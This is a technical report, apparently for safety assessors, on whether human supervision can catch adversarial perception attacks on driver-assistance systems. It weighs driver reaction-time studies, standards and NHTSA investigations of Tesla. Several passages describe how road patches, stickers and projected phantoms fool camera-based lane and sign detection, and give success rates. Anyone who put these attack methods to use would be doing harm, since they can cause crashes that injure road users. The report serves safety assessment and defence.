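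California has gone further in regulating remote staff. Zoox cites an existing state rule on training them, and Nuro says the DMV reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. After the power cut, the DMV said it was drafting regulations to hold remote drivers to high standards of safety, accountability and responsiveness. For an assessor, the most useful rule would be a maximum time for responding to a stopped car, tested with many cars requesting help at once.

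## Relying on the driver to notice and take over

The driver of a driver-assistance car sees the road directly and can act without waiting for a help request from the car. The driver can therefore correct an error faster than a remote agent can, but has to notice it first.

### Fitting a takeover into the time available

To correct the car, the driver must notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and move a hand or foot, and then the car must respond. Supervision protects people only if all of this happens before the wrong manoeuvre causes harm.

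Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, timed drivers' reactions in a simulator when the Level 2 system drifted over the centre line on a bend. On average, drivers began to move a hand 0.37 seconds after the car started to cross the line, took another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and start steering, and took a further 0.65 seconds to reach their maximum steering angle, for a total of about 1.5 seconds. The published range of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds comes from adding the limits of three confidence intervals, so it describes the average driver, and some people will be slower.

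A German review of 160 sources, cited by Paula and colleagues, puts the reaction time for braking at about 0.7 seconds when drivers expect to have to brake and at 1.0 to 1.5 seconds when they are surprised. Those drivers were controlling the car themselves.

Three perception attacks leave the driver with very different tasks.

| Attack | What the driver can notice | Time before harm | Correct response |
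|---|---|---|---|
| Road patch makes the lane appear to bend | The car drifts sideways | About 0.9 seconds to the edge of the lane | Steer back |
| Phantom makes the car brake | Braking that has already started | Depends on how close the next vehicle is | Press the accelerator |
| Patch hides a stop sign | Nothing, because the car carries on as before | None to spare at 35 mph if the driver waits for the car to brake | Brake |

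### A stop that never begins

The hidden stop sign looks like the easiest of the three for a person to catch, since the sticker usually leaves the word legible. The hard part for the driver is noticing that a car that normally stops for signs isn't stopping.

Suppose the system brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s² on a dry road. With the speed v in metres per second, the two distances are

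car's braking distance = v² / (2 × 3)

driver's stopping distance = 1.5 × v + v² / (2 × 7)

At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), the car has to start braking about 41 metres before the line. The driver needs 23.5 metres to react and 17.5 metres to brake, also 41 metres in total. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake therefore has no margin left by the time the car should have started braking.

Even that assumes the driver starts to react at the exact moment the car should have started braking. If the driver hesitates for half a second, the car ends up almost 8 metres past the line. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react, a figure researchers often use for road hazards, reaches the line at about 33 mph.

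| Speed | Car should start braking | Driver with a 1.5-second reaction must start reacting | Driver with a 2.5-second reaction must start reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 21 m before the line | 26 m | 37 m |
| 35 mph | 41 m | 41 m | 57 m |
| 45 mph | 67 m | 59 m | 79 m |

At lower speeds a crash is less severe, but the driver is less able to wait for the car to brake before taking over. At 25 mph the driver has to act 5 metres before the car would have started to brake, because reaction distance shrinks more slowly than braking distance as speed falls. A system that brakes later and harder also leaves the driver less time. OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program for more than 300 car models, blocks its own commands to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*).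 A car braking at that limit from 35 mph would start 35 metres before the line, 6 metres past the point where the driver had to act.

This problem affects only cars that usually stop for signs by themselves. If a system just keeps the lane and follows traffic, its driver has to brake at every stop sign anyway, so a hiding attack only removes a symbol from the dashboard.

A manufacturer could give the driver more time by having the car announce a planned stop earlier. If the message normally appeared 80 metres from the line, a driver who noticed it was missing would have another 39 metres, or 2.5 seconds at 35 mph. But the driver would have to look at the display at the right moment while also watching the junction.

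### The road patch that steers a car out of its lane

Lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane, can fail much faster. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed an attack to leave the driver too little time to react. A patch on the road resembles a dirty repair and leaves the real lane lines visible, but the software detects lines that bend to one side and the car steers to follow them. They counted an attack as successful only if the car reached the edge of its lane in less than 2.5 seconds, their figure for an average driver's reaction time to a road hazard.

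Researchers took 40 ten-second clips from drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads, and tested an attack to the left and one to the right on each, for 80 scenarios. They drew a patch into the camera images and calculated where a car running a 2019 version of OpenPilot would go, updating the images as its path changed. The faintest pattern succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios and took 0.903 seconds on average. Two more visible patterns succeeded every time, in about 0.89 seconds.

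The side of the car reaches the lane line at 0.9 seconds. Drivers as quick as those in Paula and colleagues' simulator would start to steer after about 0.8 seconds and finish turning the wheel after 1.5. They might well recover on an empty road, but a barrier or a truck in the next lane could leave them no room.

Sato and colleagues tested the later stages separately. They printed a road and patch at one-twelfth scale and placed OpenPilot's camera in front of it. The software steered 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had designed the patch to cause, and the effect held at 12 lighting levels. In a full simulation, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions.

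They also drove a 2019 Toyota Camry with OpenPilot at about 28 mph past cardboard boxes beside its lane, feeding the attack's errors directly into the software instead of laying a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detection as the steering. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and they never saw the automatic emergency braking engage.

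These tests cover each step from the patch to a collision, but the researchers did not drive a real car over a real patch. They also had no access to Tesla's or General Motors' software, so the results do not show whether those systems would follow the patch.

### Would a driver suspect the patch?

A driver who recognised the patch as a hazard could take over before reaching it. Sato and colleagues surveyed 100 people with driving experience, 79 of whom had used lane centring. Each looked at still images of the driver's view of the road, from 3 seconds to 1 second before the car would leave its lane, and said whether they would take over. The researchers did not tell participants that the survey was about attacks.

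Fewer than 25% of survey participants would have taken over, even with the most visible pattern and in the last image, just before the patch began to affect the steering. At 2.5 seconds before the effect, fewer than 15% would have done so for the two fainter patterns, about the same as for a clean patch. Pressing a button in a survey is very different from driving, and the survey included only people who would leave the system on when the road had no patch. The result still complicates the argument that people see what cameras misread. The participants correctly saw a dirty road with clear lane lines, so they had no reason to intervene.

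### Newer software and a simulated driver

Later research has tested defences and simulated the effect on newer software. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) describes a version of OpenPilot that adjusts its planning and steering when lane detection becomes uncertain. This reduced sideways drift under attack by 55% to 90%.

Chen and colleagues used OpenPilot 0.9.7, a much later release, in their 2025 simulations. They inserted the errors that earlier patches had caused, so their results show what would happen if a patch worked on the newer software, but not whether one would work. One attack made the software steer too far to one side, another made it overestimate the distance to the car ahead, and a third combined both. Without safeguards, all 360 runs with an attack ended in an accident. So did 12 of the 120 runs without one,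 mostly when the car ahead stopped suddenly.

The researchers then added a simulated driver who always watched the road and braked or steered after a fixed delay. The table gives the share of accidents this driver prevented without help from other safety systems.

| Attack | 1.0-second reaction | 2.5-second reaction | 3.5-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steering | 77.5% | 48.3% | 40.0% |
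| Wrong distance to the car ahead | 53.3% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| Both | 70.8% | 69.2% | 53.3% |

A quick reaction helps most against wrong steering. With the false distance, almost half the accidents still happened even when the driver reacted in one second. The simulated driver responded only to specific cues, such as a warning, an unexpected acceleration or a gap of less than a car's length, so the time before a cue appeared probably mattered more than the reaction time. A real driver might notice the closing gap sooner, or might not be looking.

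In the false-distance runs, automatic emergency braking prevented every accident when it had its own independent sensor, but only 19% when it used the same corrupted data as the rest of the car. Adding safeguards did not always help. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver, automatic braking and OpenPilot's limits on its own commands together prevented only about half. The researchers blame automatic braking for overriding the driver, but their figures fit that explanation poorly, because the driver and the command limits prevented only 38% without automatic braking.

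### Real drivers in a car that fails without warning

In many studies of takeover time, the driver gets a warning. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulated Level 3 car issues a takeover request seven seconds before it would hit an obstacle. At 35 mph, that is 110 metres of notice. Such results are of little use for judging how drivers respond to perception attacks, which trigger no request. Experiments on silent failures, in which the system makes a mistake without any warning, are the relevant ones.

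In one of these studies, Paula and colleagues gave 32 drivers, aged 24 to 46, almost 9 kilometres of faultless Level 2 driving on a country road before a bend that the system could not steer through fast enough. They copied this steering failure from road tests of a Volkswagen and a Tesla. A car was approaching in the opposite lane, and the warning came 0.35 seconds after the driver's car began to cross the line.

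One driver had been steering throughout because they had little trust in such systems. The other 31 crossed into the oncoming lane and stayed there for 1.9 seconds on average, covering about 40 metres. They had been paying attention, but 29 had their hands off the wheel, and they reacted only once the car reached the line. Drivers who had experience with these systems, and who had read a description of their limits, did no better than the others.

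The same people also experienced phantom braking. The car wrongly treated a turning vehicle as an obstacle and braked at 5 m/s² or more, with a truck close behind. The driver had to press the accelerator to override the braking.

| Response before the car stopped | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator | 7 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 7 |
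| Did nothing with the right foot | 9 |

The seven who succeeded took an average of 1.9 seconds to press the pedal, and at 5 m/s² a car loses about 21 mph in that time. Half of the 32 had just read how to override the braking, but this made no significant difference. Their hesitation was reasonable, because accelerating towards an obstacle the car has just detected is the wrong response if the obstacle is real. The person supervising a car therefore does little to protect the driver behind.

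A driver who faces a phantom may react even more slowly. This simulator sounded an alarm and showed a warning as it braked, and 26 of the 32 drivers said that was how they knew something was happening. If a phantom stop sign triggers ordinary braking, there may be no alarm.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) also simulates a failure much like the one a hiding attack causes. Participants wear a virtual reality headset while their car overtakes other traffic. The system fails to detect one motorcyclist and steers across that rider's path, so the participant has to intervene to prevent a collision. The experiment relates people's behaviour to how much control and responsibility they feel. As in Paula and colleagues' study, the failure is scripted, and nobody drives through a scene altered to fool the car's detector. These experiments can show how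 people handle the resulting error but not whether they would spot the attack.

### How attention changes with use

A simulator session lasts about an hour, but owners use these systems for months. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports on drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

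IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab later observed 29 volunteers who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The volunteers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Pilot Assist than when driving unassisted, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Some grew more distracted over the month, and others were distracted from the start. Drivers in one of the three groups were distracted for more than 30% of the time with the system on.

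Where drivers look also matters. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises research on hands-off Level 2 driving, in which people spread their gaze more widely, spent less time looking at the centre of the road and looked less often at places where hazards appear.

The month-long studies used small groups of volunteers and older cars. The Volvo results come from highways, and people may well look up more often on a street with stop signs. The studies also recorded what drivers did, without testing whether they would have caught a failure. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot that did test this. In that study, the crash came 6.2 seconds after the system failed, and 40% of drivers did not react in time to avoid it. A road patch leaves drivers far less time.

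### Monitoring hands and eyes

Manufacturers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. The older method detects hands on the wheel. Under the UN steering rule that Paula and colleagues' simulator followed, a driver can let go for 15 seconds before a message appears and 30 seconds before an alarm sounds. The system switches off 15 seconds after the alarm starts. At 100 km/h a car covers more than 400 metres before the first message, while a road patch can push it out of its lane in about a second.

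Drivers also learn to satisfy the check. In a second month-long study, IIHS and AgeLab gave a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. They drove more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. Electronics360 reports that about half came when the driver had one hand on the wheel. Malay Mail (2024) reports that the drivers took about three seconds on average to respond, usually by nudging the wheel. Many quickly learned the interval between reminders, so they could silence the system without looking up for long.

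Because a routine reminder is not urgent, three seconds is not a fair estimate of how quickly these people would have reacted to a hazard. The study does show, however, that a log of prompt responses to warnings is weak evidence that the driver was watching the road.

A camera aimed at the driver's face can check where the driver is looking, which a steering wheel sensor cannot. Its effect depends on how soon the system reacts and how it responds. In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including how they monitor the driver, and rated 11 of them "poor". Even with good monitoring, drivers can still believe that the car needs no supervision. In an IIHS survey reported in Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022), 53% of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise, which has a driver-facing camera, were comfortable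 treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. These figures describe attitudes, and some of the difference between systems may come from who buys them.

Monitoring can remove the delay caused by looking away, but drivers still need time to react. The drivers who crossed the centre line in Paula and colleagues' simulator were already watching the road.

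### When drivers do intervene in time

Drivers did best in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020). Twenty people supervised a simulated car that drove round bends at 18 mph and began to drift off line in every run, sometimes almost imperceptibly. Their hands rested on the wheel, and they took control with a lever behind it. In the data from 19 of them, the car left the road in 9 runs, or 0.25%, even though half the runs included a memory task.

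The conditions were close to ideal for taking over, because these people knew that failures were coming, had almost nothing else to look at, and had between 2.2 and 19.5 seconds before the car would have left the road. Even 2.2 seconds is more than twice the time that Sato and colleagues' patch allowed.

Drivers also waited about 0.64 seconds longer to take over for every additional second available, so only about 0.36 seconds became extra margin. Most of the variation in that margin came from the same person reacting differently from one run to the next, so a company could not solve the problem by selecting or training only the quickest drivers.

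Mole and colleagues used their data to estimate what would happen on faster roads if a car stopped turning in a bend. On a rural road at 60 mph the driver would have 1.6 seconds before leaving the lane, and on a motorway at 70 mph about 2.7 seconds. Adding one second of delay, roughly what earlier research attributes to surprise, raised the predicted share of lane exits to more than 75%.

Practice may recover some of that second. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) analysed 304 takeovers by 104 people and found fewer unsafe takeovers among those who had experienced a handover before. By contrast, owning a car with the feature or reading its manual did not help Paula and colleagues' drivers. But silent failures are rare, so most drivers would meet their first one unprepared.

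Drivers have the best chance against an error that develops slowly and that they can correct with a familiar movement. If a car misreads a 35 mph limit as 85 and accelerates at 2 m/s², OpenPilot's maximum, it reaches about 48 mph after three seconds. The driver can feel the acceleration, knows the real limit from the sign or the street, and only has to brake, as McAfee's test driver did. A person can also recognise a projected pedestrian as flat, but by then the car may already have braked. If an attack hides a stop sign from the car, the driver can still brake for every stop sign without waiting for the car, but that means not using the part of the system that the attack targets.

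## Deciding whether driver supervision counts as a safeguard

The drivers in those experiments often reacted too late, even when they were watching the road. A manufacturer can still count drivers as a safeguard in its safety case, within limits that several bodies have set. ISO, the international standards organisation, publishes two standards for errors that arise without an attacker, and a third, published jointly with SAE International, for attacks. United Nations vehicle regulations bind carmakers in the countries that apply them, including the EU's members. The United States does not apply them, and NHTSA instead investigates defects in cars already on the road.

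### How ISO 26262 rates the driver

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard on severity (how badly it could injure someone, S0 to S3), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, E0 to E4) and controllability (how likely the people involved are to avoid harm). Together, these ratings set an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously the company must develop the system. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper on faults in in-wheel motors, lists four levels, from A, the least stringent, to D.

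| Class | Meaning | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure given |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult or impossible to control | Less than 90% |

The percentages are guidance from an annex to the standard. The consultancy Kugler Maag points out that the person who reacts does not have to be the driver, since a pedestrian might jump out of the way. It also notes that the classes refer to average drivers, so a company has to define "average".

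ISO 26262 lets engineers assume a licensed driver who is fit to drive and takes due care, although they should also consider foreseeable misuse. This assumption suits a sudden steering fault in an ordinary car, because the driver is already steering. It may suit Level 2 driver assistance less well, because the average user may have used the system for months and look at the road less often than at the start.

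Testing can support a rating, but it takes many drivers. Under the annex, a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers succeed is enough for C2. If only 86% of all drivers could cope, 20 successes in a row would still occur about 5% of the time, so the test doesn't quite establish the 90% required for C2. Showing 90% with 95% confidence would take 29 drivers without a failure, and showing the 99% required for C1 would take 299. A company that claims C1 for its supervising drivers should therefore have either a very large test or a strong argument from physics.

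ISO 26262 can also matter in court. German law excuses a manufacturer that could not have recognised a defect with the technology of the time, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), which describes the standard as a more or less complete record of that technology for functional safety.

### Rating a hard stop for a phantom

Suppose a phantom makes a car brake hard on a motorway with another car close behind. The supervising driver can prevent a collision by pressing the accelerator, and the driver behind can prevent it by braking in time. If p and q are the shares of drivers who succeed at each, and the two are independent, then

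share avoiding harm = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The table assumes that 80% of following drivers would stop in time without help, and that severity and exposure have the highest ratings, S3 and E4. At those ratings, C1 leads to ASIL B and C3 to ASIL D.

| Supervising driver | p | Share avoiding harm | Class | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive and overrides promptly | 95% | 99% | C1 | B |
| Attentive but hesitates | 22% | 84% | C3 | D |
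| Inattentive | 0% | 80% | C3 | D |

The 22% comes from Paula and colleagues' simulator, where 7 of 32 drivers pressed the accelerator before the car stopped. The other two values of p are assumptions. Replacing an inattentive driver with a prompt one changes the class by two steps, but replacing them with a driver who watches and hesitates does not change it. A manufacturer that rates this hazard C1 because "the driver is attentive" is relying on the top row, and needs evidence that people override a phantom stop quickly.

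The driver of the car behind matters just as much as the supervising driver. If 92% of following drivers could stop in time, the hazard would be C2 even with nobody supervising the braking car. The two drivers are also not independent, since a quick override gives the car behind more room.

Owners' complaints give a milder picture of phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation covering 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Tesla and the agency had received reports on about 25,900 vehicles. In a typical report, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with nothing ahead. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the agency identified no collisions. It closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard", but said this did not rule out a defect.

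Those reports support a favourable rating for brief braking that does not stop the car. They are less helpful for a phantom that stays in view, because the simulated car in Paula and colleagues' study braked to a standstill with a truck behind it. The complaints also came from people who got through the event and chose to write in. NHTSA was judging whether to pursue a defect and did not assign a controllability class.

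### A working car that misreads the road

A camera that reads a taped 35 mph sign as 85 may not be malfunctioning as ISO 26262 defines it, because each component does what its designers intended and the detector isn't good enough for that sign. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such performance limits. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a limit and lead to dangerous behaviour, such as a stop sign reflected in a shop window. They then have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from conditions nobody has thought of yet.

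ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse that makes a hazard harder to control. A driver who is looking at a phone can't correct the car when it misreads a sign, even though the driver didn't cause the error. A maker that can foresee this has to address it in the design, for example by monitoring the driver or restricting where the feature works. An instruction in the manual is unlikely to be enough when the maker knows many owners ignore it. The standard excludes deliberate abuse that clearly violates the intended use, so the maker's duties largely depend on whether it treats a driver who has stopped watching as a case of foreseeable misuse or deliberate abuse.

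ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats. It covers errors caused by a sign that sun and dirt have made unreadable, but if someone makes the sign unreadable with stickers, the error arguably falls under a different standard and often goes to a different team in the company.

### When someone causes the error on purpose

ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on a vehicle's electronic systems. Engineers using it rate the risk of an attack by combining the damage it could do with how feasible it is, which can depend on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. McAfee's strip of tape would rate as easy on equipment and opportunity, because tape costs almost nothing and the sign stands on a public road. Finding out where to put the tape took expertise, but later attackers need much less of it once the method is published, so a company should revisit the rating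 after a disclosure.

The standard rates injuries on the severity classes of ISO 26262 but has no separate controllability rating. An attack that could kill someone therefore starts at the top of the scale, however alert the driver is. A company may argue that drivers would usually avoid the worst outcome, but it then has to justify the lower rating.

An attacker considerably weakens the case for counting driver supervision as a safeguard. The percentages in ISO 26262 describe drivers facing faults that occur at arbitrary moments, most of them harmless. An attacker can place a patch at a bend beside a barrier, or wait with a projector until a truck is following closely. Even if 95% of drivers could control a hazard on average, most might fail to at the place and time the attacker chose.

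UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling cars. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber risk, assess and reduce the risks to each type of vehicle, and keep looking for new attacks after sale. The regulation prescribes no formula for rating risk, so it has no rule on how far a driver's response may lower the rating. An annex lists threats to consider. The closest to a perception attack is manipulating the information a sensor collects, and the example given is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

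A sticker on a sign can affect a camera in a similar way without altering the car. Because Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity in terms of threats to electrical and electronic components, a company could claim that an altered sign falls outside it. The company could also tell an ISO 21448 assessor that deliberate tampering is a cybersecurity matter. Anyone judging a disclosed attack should ask whether the cybersecurity analysis or the ISO 21448 analysis included it, and whether either one counted the driver as a safeguard.

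### What UN Regulation 171 requires of driver assistance

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, including where the driver is looking, and warn with increasing urgency if not. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, and a driver who repeatedly ignores the warnings must temporarily lose access to the system. Drivers must be able to override the system, and manufacturers may not mislead customers about what it can do.

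These duties apply whether an attacker or a worn sign caused the misreading. They make long inattention less likely, but Regulation 171 allows drivers to look away for several seconds before the first warning, which is longer than the road patch attack takes. Approval under the regulation is therefore decent evidence that the driver will usually be watching, but weak evidence that they can act in time.

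### The Autopilot investigation

The United States has no equivalent rule, so NHTSA took up the same problem through defect investigations. In August 2021 it opened an inquiry into Teslas on Autopilot that had crashed into emergency vehicles at the roadside, and in 2022 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the results.

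Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They set aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. In other crashes, the car lost its grip on a slippery road, or the driver cancelled the automatic steering without realising it while the cruise control stayed on.

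For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

In the 135 incidents where NHTSA could trace the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. The drivers had nevertheless satisfied Tesla's checks on their engagement. NHTSA concluded that the design had not kept them engaged, and called Tesla an industry outlier for pairing a weak engagement system with a driver-assistance system that would operate almost anywhere. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off when a driver corrected it, whereas other makers' systems paused and resumed. The agency thought that this, along with the name "Autopilot", could discourage drivers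 from taking part in the driving.

This is strong evidence that drivers could satisfy the car's check without supervising the car. It cannot be used to assign a controllability class, though, because crash records leave out drivers who braked in time. It is also weak evidence of how well an attentive driver handles a sudden error, since most of these hazards were in view for several seconds.

### The recall and the inquiry into whether it worked

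Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023. Its report to NHTSA said that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", which put the defect in the car's design rather than in the drivers. The remedy was a software update with five parts:

- an optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the lever and makes an accidental steering override cancel the cruise control too
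- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger alerts, placed higher on the screen in some models

NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024 and immediately opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether Tesla's recall update worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, reports 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, nine of them frontal. With the cabin camera covered, the agency's test centre could find no difference between when warnings began before the update and when they began after it. The one-pull setting was off by default in recalled cars, and a driver could change it while driving.

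Twenty crashes do not show that the remedy failed, because the letter doesn't give the distance the updated cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would allow a proper comparison, but it does not appear to have published a result.

### Tesla's supervised self-driving software

Two later investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and both involve failures more like those a perception attack could cause. In October 2025 NHTSA began examining traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, with 23 people injured. Some cars drove through red lights, and others moved into oncoming lanes. At least some of the red-light crashes appeared to happen after the car had stopped completely.

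The agency accepted that the driver of a Level 2 car remains fully responsible, but it still set out to examine whether some of the software's moves "forestall the driver's supervision" when they come unexpectedly, and whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond. An assessor can apply the same test to a disclosed attack. If a car stops correctly at a red light and then pulls away because a projection makes the light look green, the driver has the same legal duty as before but may have only a second or so to carry it out.

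The other investigation began in October 2024 and concerns glare, fog and dust. By March 2026 it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes reviewed, the software either failed to notice that its cameras were impaired or gave no alert until just before impact. The software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

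NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and listed six more potentially related incidents for study (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and this step typically precedes a recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. In July, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that drivers may not have known that the software was impaired or that they needed to intervene. The agency asked how many seconds pass between an impairment and its detection, and between detection and the alert.

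That case is most relevant to hiding attacks, since a car cannot warn anyone about something it has missed. But it involved sunlight rather than an attack, and NHTSA has not ruled on an altered scene in any of these investigations. The red-light inquiry does not appear to have led to a published finding.

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a marked closure on Interstate 80 in California and seriously injured two officers in a patrol car. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, which investigators had not confirmed. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in federal filings that listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged. Redactions in those filings make it hard for outsiders to tell what the drivers were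 doing.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A court deciding responsibility for a particular crash can assign some to each side. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys and bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

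In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company alone. The trial court upheld the award, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the Eleventh Circuit in July 2026 to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce them to about $129 million, based on Tesla's $43 million in compensation. A manufacturers' association argued that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang (2026), *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replied that the jury had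 enough evidence to find that the driver, McGee, was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley (2026), *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still blaming the driver's recklessness alone (Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company partly responsible even when the driver plainly wasn't watching. The 33% share applies only to this crash, not to driver-assistance makers in general, and the appeal may overturn it. Nobody had tampered with the junction, so the jury did not have to consider an attacker, whose share of the blame might have reduced both the driver's and the company's.

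### California and the name "Autopilot"

California's DMV addressed the question by challenging Tesla's advertising. In November 2023 it accused Tesla of misleading customers by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and by claiming that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The department adopted that finding on 16 December, according to its statement in SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* (2026).

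The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to act on its use of the name "Autopilot", though press reports put the period at 90 days. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and had already added "(Supervised)" to Full Self-Driving. In February 2026 the department dropped the threat of suspension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026).

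The decision concerned what Tesla told buyers, not how closely drivers watch the road, whether the name contributed to any crash, or how the cars respond to altered signs. It weakens the argument that drivers always knew they had to supervise, at least for people who bought their cars under the old description. Those customers may find it harder to sue as a group. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californians sue Tesla as a class over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

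## Judging manufacturers' replies to disclosed attacks

When researchers disclose a perception attack, the manufacturer usually replies long before any regulator or court does, often in a few sentences to a journalist. The best-known reply is that the driver must pay attention. Companies have given several others, and an assessor needs different evidence to check each one.

### Tesla and the stickers at a junction

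*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent, reports three findings about a Tesla Model S. The researchers had broken into the car's Autopilot computer through a software flaw, so they could feed it images and read the results. They started the wipers on a dry windscreen by showing the car a picture on a screen, steered the car with a wireless gamepad, and used stickers on the road to lead Autopilot into the oncoming lane.

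In its lane experiment, Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to hide a real line. Patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but the lab judged that a driver would notice even the smallest change that worked. Creating a false line was much easier. A few small stickers at a junction were enough for Autopilot to detect a lane line and follow it towards the wrong side of the road. The lab suspected that real lines were hard to hide because Tesla had trained its network on many broken and half-covered lines. That training probably also made the network more likely to mistake a few specks for a line.

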